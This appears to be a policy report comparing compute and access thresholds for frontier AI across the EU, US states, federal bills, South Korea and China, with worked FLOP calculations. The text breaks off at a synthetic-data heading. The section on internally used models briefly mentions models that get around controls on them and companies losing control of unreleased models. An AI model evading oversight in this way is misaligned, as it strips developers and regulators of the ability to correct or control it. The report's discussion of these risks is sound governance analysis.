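# Shared compute and model-access thresholds for frontier AI: options for governance across borders

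## What are compute and access thresholds, and why would states share them?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which an AI model, its developer or a data centre comes under oversight, or above which the law forbids the activity. An access threshold determines which buyers in which countries may receive advanced AI chips, and who may use the strongest models. Governments have mostly set these thresholds on their own, though the European Union has one compute threshold for all its members. Whether more states could set them together matters in practice because the chips, data centres, developers and users of a single model are seldom all in one country.

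### Making and using a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, they run huge amounts of text, images and other data through the model while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on a narrower set of examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

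For years, progress came mainly from pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they are used. A law that counts only pre-training compute would therefore leave out a growing source of progress.

Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Some developers publish their weights. These open-weight models cannot be recalled, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell remote access, so that they can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. However, Bengio and colleagues note that distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, can spread advanced capabilities even when the original weights stay private.

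Running one copy of a model takes much less computing power than training it, which is one reason to regulate development as well as use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that once a model's weights are public or stolen, no regulator could reliably find every machine running them, whereas frontier training runs are large and happen in few places.

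### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

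Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through an example with Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. In a week, which has 604,800 seconds, it executes

312 × 10^12 × 604,800 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the best-known threshold, would therefore need about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 50,000 A100s running for nearly eleven weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips do not sustain their rated speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run would cost about $70 million, assuming the newer H100 chip at $1.80 an hour and excluding staff and trial runs.

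### Why regulators chose compute

A regulator trying to identify the few models that might cause large-scale harm needs a measure that is easy to take and available early. Test scores come too late because they require a finished model. Developers calculate training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, if only to budget for it. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure afterwards without seeing the model or the data. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer might tune a model to score just below a benchmark threshold, but cutting training compute while using the same algorithms produces a weaker model. Because the cost of training rises in proportion to compute, a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms.

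The argument depends on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. These relationships are all imprecise, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They propose using it only as an initial filter, followed by evaluations of the model to determine what safeguards it needs. Doubts about the filter have grown since they wrote, as more of the capability gains have come from outside pre-training.

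Compute also has the advantage of being physical. Data, algorithms and weights are information, which anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, can serve only a limited number of users at once, and its owner can disconnect any of them. Large data centres are also conspicuous. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 sites worldwide in 2023 were in the size class used to train GPT-4, a leading model that year. They concede that a state could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that satellite images of a data centre don't show what its chips are computing.

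Outsiders can also make a reasonable estimate of the number of chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, uses company accounts and analysts' reports to put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. This unit converts every type of chip into the number of H100s with the same performance. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the capacity that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025. Its data miss some owners, so the true share may differ.

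### The chip supply chain

Only a few firms can make these chips. The Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC of Taiwan accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. Samsung's share of revenue from it reached 33% in the second quarter of 2026, behind SK hynix (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). TSMC then joins the processor and memory, a step called advanced packaging.

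Four American chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory sold in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates of their share of advanced packaging range from roughly 80% to over 90%. The four companies used only about 12% of advanced processor production, because phones and ordinary computers use the same factories. Memory and packaging therefore limited AI chip production more than processor manufacturing did that year.

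A government with authority over one of these firms can affect AI development abroad. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory in 2024 until new US export controls nearly closed that market, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). This leverage may not last, because Huawei already sells its own AI chips, and Sastry and colleagues warn that controls give those excluded a reason to build a separate supply chain.

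### Trigger, cap and allocation

Lawmakers can use a threshold in three ways. A trigger starts oversight duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing for dangerous capabilities, while the activity stays lawful. A cap forbids anything above it. An allocation rule determines who receives chips or models, usually based on the chip's performance, the buyer's country or the user's identity rather than on any particular training run. Sastry and colleagues describe one way to build a cap into hardware, which is to limit how fast chips can communicate with one another so that nobody can combine enough of them for a very large run.

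The harm from a badly set threshold depends on whether it serves as a trigger or a cap. A trigger set too low causes paperwork and some unnecessary testing. A cap set too low outlaws harmless research, and one set too high stops nothing. Heim and Koessler propose that crude measures should carry light duties and that stricter duties should begin at higher thresholds. By that standard, a cap based on compute alone relies heavily on a weak proxy. Supporters of a cap have to argue that the danger is grave enough to justify acting before anyone has tested the model, and Sastry and colleagues accept compute-based controls for risks of that kind.

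President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect in law. For models trained with more than 10^26 operations, companies had to tell the government about current or planned training, report how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. A separate threshold, measured in operations per second, applied to large computing clusters. The order did not ban any models. President Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office.

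By then the European Union had adopted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Pistillo and colleagues record that California's legislature had also passed a bill with a threshold of 10^26, which the governor vetoed. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP exceeded the European threshold but not the American one.

### The case for sharing a line

Negotiating a common rule takes time, and a government that agrees to one can no longer change it alone. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) seeks to identify where cooperation is worth these drawbacks. It examines nine areas of AI policy against four factors that give states a reason to act together: harm that crosses borders, regulatory arbitrage, uneven capacity to govern, and interoperability.

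Harm across borders is the simplest of these to see. If a model trained in one country helps someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid, the victims may live anywhere, and a strict compute threshold at home does not apply to a reckless training run abroad. The problem is worse for model access. Even if ten governments require a dangerous model to stay behind remote access, everyone can download comparable weights if an eleventh lets a developer publish them.

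Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest. A developer can do this without shipping any chips, by renting computing power in a foreign data centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this as a gap in US chip controls and discusses a bill that would treat remote access to compute as an export, so that cloud companies would have to check who their customers are. The case for leaving the gap open is that it lets the US government see what Chinese technology companies are doing, keeps them as customers of American firms, and preserves leverage for later. Users of models can also turn to a provider in a country that does not screen them. Arbitrage in compute is limited because developers cannot quickly move their own large data centres, which can cost billions of dollars and need permits and a power supply.

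States differ in their capacity to govern AI because the hardware is unevenly distributed. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, point out that compute-based governance is open to states with AI data centres on their territory. A country with none can set a compute threshold in law but has no one to apply it to. It also depends on others for access to strong models and for the expertise to test them. Sharing thresholds would let such a country draw on inspections and evaluations done elsewhere, but could equally bind it to thresholds that the countries hosting the hardware set for their own purposes. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) treats wider access to AI as a task for international bodies alongside safety standards, because a lack of computing power and training keeps some groups from benefiting.

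Interoperability is possibly the easiest factor to act on. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of common technical standards, notes that one system may count as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another, so its developer has to pay for duplicate assessments. Two states may set different compute thresholds, or set the same threshold but count different stages of training towards it. A customer whom a provider in one country has vetted for model access may have to repeat the process with a provider in another.

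On these four factors, Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from international action in overseeing compute providers and evaluating models. They find lower or mixed benefits for the distribution of chips. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary from the Centre for Future Generations, one of the paper's publishers, would leave such areas to national governments or lighter cooperation. The concentrated supply chain helps explain the difference, because a few governments can already withhold chips by themselves and may see little to gain from sharing the decision with the countries they refuse. The four factors also cover only the reasons states might want a common rule, and rivals with strong reasons to want one may still not trust each other to keep it.

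That problem of trust runs through the options for cooperation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes up several of them, including an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a bargain over chips like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and looks for ways to assure governments that nobody is conducting a secret frontier training run. The main forms, roughly from the loosest to the most demanding, are:

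- Parallel national laws: each state legislates for itself, perhaps copying a neighbour's number.
- Mutual recognition: states keep their own laws but accept one another's tests or filings.
- Export-control clubs: the states that make chips and chipmaking machines agree on whom to refuse.
- A bilateral deal: two leading powers, most obviously the United States and China, accept the same limits on each other's developers.
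- A treaty: many states adopt a common line, usually with a body to check that they keep to it.

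## Which thresholds are already in law, and how far do they agree?

All the compute thresholds now in law trigger duties for developers rather than limit how much compute they can use. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use 10^26. China regulates AI services without a compute threshold. These laws impose fairly similar duties but differ much more on which developers they cover.

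### The European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, so this duty can begin before training ends. In the notification, the developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

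The Commission can also designate models below 10^25 and amend the threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds no equally direct power in California. A draft of the state's law would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, subject to the legislature's approval, but the final law omitted this. The omission is odd because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly on the ground that small specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones.

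Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act describes the duties only in broad terms, so a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Developers who sign the Code agree to have outside experts evaluate their models, unless a similar model has already proved safe enough or they cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies objected that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not assess their own work.

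### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Other laws count operations differently (covered in the next section).

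The state laws use the revenue test only to determine which developers count as large, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. CSIS mistakenly describes the test as a condition for any coverage. A company with $200 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 must still publish a report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. California defines that risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

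SB 53 lets each company decide most of what goes into its framework. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this as a way for the state to gather evidence from companies, which hold most of the technical knowledge, by having them disclose their practices and checking what they disclose. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The weakness is that a company with a modest framework can comply fully.

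An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of at least $100 million, as well as distilled models that cost at least $5 million. CSIS links the distilled-model category to the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, and notes that the wording would have missed small, capable models made by any other technique. The legislature dropped that category, along with mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protections. The amended act, signed in March 2026, uses California's two thresholds and applies from January 2027.

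Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, follows much the same pattern. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a third-party evaluation. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

Two more state bills are pending. The Massachusetts bill would adopt the same numbers as California. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would instead set its thresholds in dollars, covering a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent over $100 million on compute for its models in the previous year. CSIS reads this as an attempt to cover models like R1, where a cheap final training run depends on hundreds of earlier experiments.

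Many American laws and bills take their 10^26 threshold from President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. CSIS argues that the American and European rules evolved together because the same companies, academics and campaign groups advised on both. Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 before he worked on the European code. That history makes a common standard easier to imagine. But the agreement among the states is poor evidence that 10^26 is the right number, since they mostly copied it from one source.

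### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A presidential decree, rather than the act itself, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and adds conditions on how advanced the system is and how widely it could affect people's lives and rights. A covered company must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. A company that defies a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

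In China, a company's duties depend on whether the public can use its service. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Much of the assessment concerns what the model will say, including on politics. The rules therefore cover a small model behind a popular chatbot but exempt a very large one that a company or research institute never offers to the public.

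| Jurisdiction | Compute threshold | Revenue test | What starts the duties | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | Crossing the threshold, for a model meant for the EU market | Notify within two weeks; evaluate; reduce risks; report incidents; secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
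| California | 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Start of training, for the framework; release, for the model report | Framework; model report; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | 10^26 | As in California | Much as in California | Framework; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
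| Illinois | 10^26 | As in California | Much as in California | As in California, plus third-party evaluation | Not confirmed |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP, plus conditions on technology and risk | None | Providing the system in South Korea | Manage risks; monitor incidents; submit results to the ministry | 30 million won |
| China | None | None | Offering a service to the public | Security assessment; algorithm filing | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |

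### Two models under every regime

Suppose a start-up with $200 million in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it worldwide. The training compute is three times the European threshold and three-tenths of the American one.

In the EU the start-up must notify the Commission and carry out the full set of duties, unless it can show that the model poses no systemic risk. Its small revenue doesn't exempt it. The maximum fine is 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a small company can face a proportionally larger fine. For this start-up, 3% of its $200 million revenue is only $6 million, so the maximum is €15 million, more than 7% of its revenue. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea impose no frontier duties on it. In China it would need a security assessment if it offered a public chatbot, as it would with a model a hundredth of the size.

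A company with $8 billion in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP meets every compute threshold in the table. It must publish a framework in California and, from January, in New York, and it needs a third-party evaluation in Illinois. In the EU it has the same duties as the start-up, and in South Korea it must manage and report risks if the model also meets the decree's other conditions. In China, its duties again depend only on the service it offers.

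The maximum fine for this company would be $240 million in Europe. In California it would be $1 million per violation, or about one eight-thousandth of the company's annual revenue, though a single failure might produce several violations. South Korea's fine would be negligible for a company this size. The state laws probably influence such a company more through publicity and the risk of being caught breaking a public promise than through the fines themselves.

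Reporting deadlines also vary. If the model caused a serious cybersecurity breach that met each state's definition of a critical incident, the company would have five days to report it under the European code, 72 hours in New York, and 15 days in California and Illinois. The European code also covers a wider range of harm, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and it requires companies to report even a single death within ten days.

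The two regions therefore differ mainly on models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Rijo cites a count by Epoch AI of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25, from 12 developers, as of June 2025. CSIS, using Epoch AI's figures for May 2026, finds only three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The two totals don't match, and neither should be treated as a list of regulated models. CSIS infers that SB 53 covers only xAI and OpenAI, which made the three largest models, but the law applies to the compute a developer actually used, which leading developers seldom publish. A later section examines the separate dispute over whether the European threshold now covers too many ordinary models.

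### Models kept for internal use

A developer may use a finished model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If legal duties start at release, the developer's strongest model can be the one with the least oversight. Some dangers don't depend on release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, and a model with access to company systems can get around the controls on it. The company may also use an unreleased model to speed up development of the next one.

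Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders in September with a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute. The groups complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and they want models examined before both internal and external deployment. The letter is advocacy, and it mentions the summer's incidents without describing what happened in each.

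The company with $8 billion might use its new model only for its own research. The EU Act covers models placed on the market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company has duties during development if it plans to release the model in Europe eventually, but otherwise it may have no duties at all. South Korea's act applies to companies that provide AI to others, and China's rules exempt AI that is not offered to the public.

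California's SB 53 requires more. The company became a frontier developer when it began training, so its framework must already cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that the model evades oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its own assessments of those risks, by default every three months, and report critical incidents. It doesn't have to publish a model report, because it has released nothing, and no official or independent evaluator has to test the model. The state therefore has little means of checking the company's assessments. Ziosi accepts that SB 53 needs strengthening, and names AI that fully automates AI research as one of the problems California has yet to address.

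Extending the duties to all internal use would slow ordinary research and safety testing, because developers constantly run unfinished versions of a model and would have to complete a full evaluation before each use. A law could instead require testing only before extensive internal use, a phrase SB 53 already uses for the decisions a framework must cover, but it would then have to define "extensive".

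The choice of starting event matters for any shared threshold. Two governments could agree on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and still learn about the same model a year apart if one counts from training and the other from release.

### The federal position in the United States

No federal law has replaced the compute threshold that President Trump revoked in January 2025. His administration has mostly opposed AI regulation, and in December 2025 it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Its attitude to frontier models began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own.

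According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring a government review before release. Its June executive order set up only a voluntary programme, in which companies give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Also in June, the government used export controls, which a later section covers, to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

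In October the White House and several leading AI companies released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls it a voluntary path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Londono broadly welcomes the commitment but says it leaves questions unanswered.

In practice, the government's role is larger than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. It also says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. With this kind of approval, the federal government can respond quickly to a dangerous model of any size. But no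 statute sets a threshold for it, so developers cannot tell from a published number whether they need approval, and foreign governments have no rule to copy or recognise.

Congress has spent much of 2026 debating whether a federal law should preempt, or override, the state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered one of a growing number of proposals, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft used the states' 10^26 threshold but, as FPF notes, applied a revenue test even to the basic category of frontier developer. It set penalties of up to $1 million a day.

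In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents as part of the same effort. Its definitions, set out in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), are the most detailed in any of the federal bills. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. Duties then increase in three tiers:

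- Any frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a framework, undergo an annual audit, and report catastrophic risks from its models, including risks from internal use.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

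The start-up in the earlier example would fall outside the bill, since its model is below 10^26. The larger company would be in the top tier only if it had spent $10 billion on AI in three years. Spending is a useful addition to the revenue test, because a well-funded laboratory can train a frontier model before it has sold much. The July version let officials raise the compute threshold by rule but not lower it, so they could not have responded to a dangerous model trained with less compute. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Defying such an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

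Supporters and critics of this design disagree over who should set the safety standard. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the July bill for licensing expert verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because expertise and good practice change quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners want the government to set binding standards and state laws to be free to go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

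A lower threshold doesn't make a law stricter, as the reactions to Anthropic's leaked October draft bill illustrate. The draft set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), objected that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably an obstacle to stopping a dangerous release. Both objections can be right, since a bill may cover many developers and require little of them.

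By early December, three proposals led the debate, but none was law. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the July bill, none would override stronger state laws.

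| Proposal | Which models it covers | Who checks them | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations in the July version, with tiers by revenue and spending | Independent verification organisations | Emergency orders; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
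| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards; emergency orders; limits on the pace of development |

Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in MONITOR and SAFE AI but give no compute thresholds for either. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also refers to frontier models without giving a numerical threshold. It is therefore much less clear how many developers either bill would reach than what it would do to them.

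The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with internal use, because government evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it even to its own staff. CAISI could also require developers to stay within limits on capability growth or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one such input, so the bill could turn an American compute threshold from a trigger for obligations into a cap. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other measures after 18 months.

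## How is training compute measured, and what gets counted?

The laws in the previous section refer to a number of operations, which no meter in a data centre records. Developers estimate it from either the model's design or the chips they used. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the disagreement is over which parts of a model's development to count. That choice can determine whether a law applies to the model.

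### Two ways to estimate it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in training, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each of its parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. The training algorithm then works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives the standard formula:

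training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend this formula for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Other models, called mixtures of experts, consist of many subnetworks, only a few of which process each token. For these models, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, advises counting only the parameters active for each token.

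Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is just above the European threshold. If the model had a trillion parameters in total, someone who used the total by mistake would get 1.2 × 10^26 and place the model above California's threshold too.

The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. The gap would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long documents.

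The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Suppose the developer in the example has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly that of an H100, and a utilisation of 40%. Together they perform

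10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

and reach 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

Hardware records cover everything the chips did, including complicated training procedures that the formula would miss, and a developer can share the records without revealing the model's design. However, they don't show how many operations each technique used, and they leave out work done on another company's chips. The formula can assign compute to each stage of training, but it needs parameter and token counts that many companies treat as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation and would have developers report both figures, so that a large gap between them prompts questions.

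### How an error can move a model across a threshold

The example model is only 20% above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a modest error could make it appear to fall below. If the developer knew the number of chips and days but had to guess the utilisation, any guess below one-third would put the estimate under the threshold. Utilisation usually ranges from 20% to 60%, which gives estimates from 6 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

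Number format can have a similar effect. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so at the same utilisation the cluster could finish the example run in about 17 days using 8-bit numbers. An outsider who knew the run took 17 days but assumed 16-bit training would calculate only 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The European guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, whereas the chip performance scores in US export law depend partly on the length of the numbers. Erben and colleagues support equal counting because precision makes only a slight difference to the capability of models trained with the same number of operations. They are less consistent about BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with much less demanding operations on one-bit numbers. For large BitNet models, they suggest that the 6 in the formula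 could fall to 0.16, which would reduce the example to 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. But they derive the 0.16 from energy use, so it doesn't belong in a law that counts operations. The AI Act, unlike California's law, doesn't mention integer operations, so a developer that trained with them might have grounds to dispute its total.

Even developers with full information get different answers from the two methods. Erben and colleagues compared the methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose using the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures' product), although the annex to their study gives the harmonic mean instead. The choice of mean could decide a close case. If one method gave 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean just below it.

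The Commission accepts any method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. This tolerance is reasonable for a trigger but would be harder to accept for a cap.

### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

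California's definition is shorter. It covers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as "other material modifications" to the model, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's definition follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so the points below about California should also apply to New York.

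#### Reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a model typically writes many answers for a scoring system to grade, and generating them can take far more compute than the weight updates that follow. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, generating each move took about 540 times as many operations as training on it, so counting only the weight updates would have left out more than 99% of the total.

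The European guidelines don't mention this step by name, but the most natural reading is that it counts, because it contributes to the model's capabilities and produces private training data. Developers may leave out the compute used to train a separate reward model for grading. California's definition includes reinforcement learning without distinguishing between these steps. The question matters more as developers use more compute for post-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, while fine-tuning took roughly 1% for Llama 3.1 405B.

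#### Fine-tuning

Both Europe and California count a developer's own fine-tuning. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run starts as part of the same model, even after release. A model released below the threshold can therefore cross it through later updates, and the developer has to keep counting.

Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the modified model, as its provider, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that means more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or nearly 7 trillion tokens of further training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level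 above which the Commission generally considers a model general-purpose. The rule uses a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute with a larger model. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

The rule leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the first company stayed below it and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so neither has to notify the Commission. A single company that did all the work would have to. The Commission could still designate the model individually.

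California's definition sets no such fraction. It adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run, so a company that lightly fine-tuned an open-weight model already above 10^26 operations could arguably count as having trained a frontier model.

#### Synthetic data

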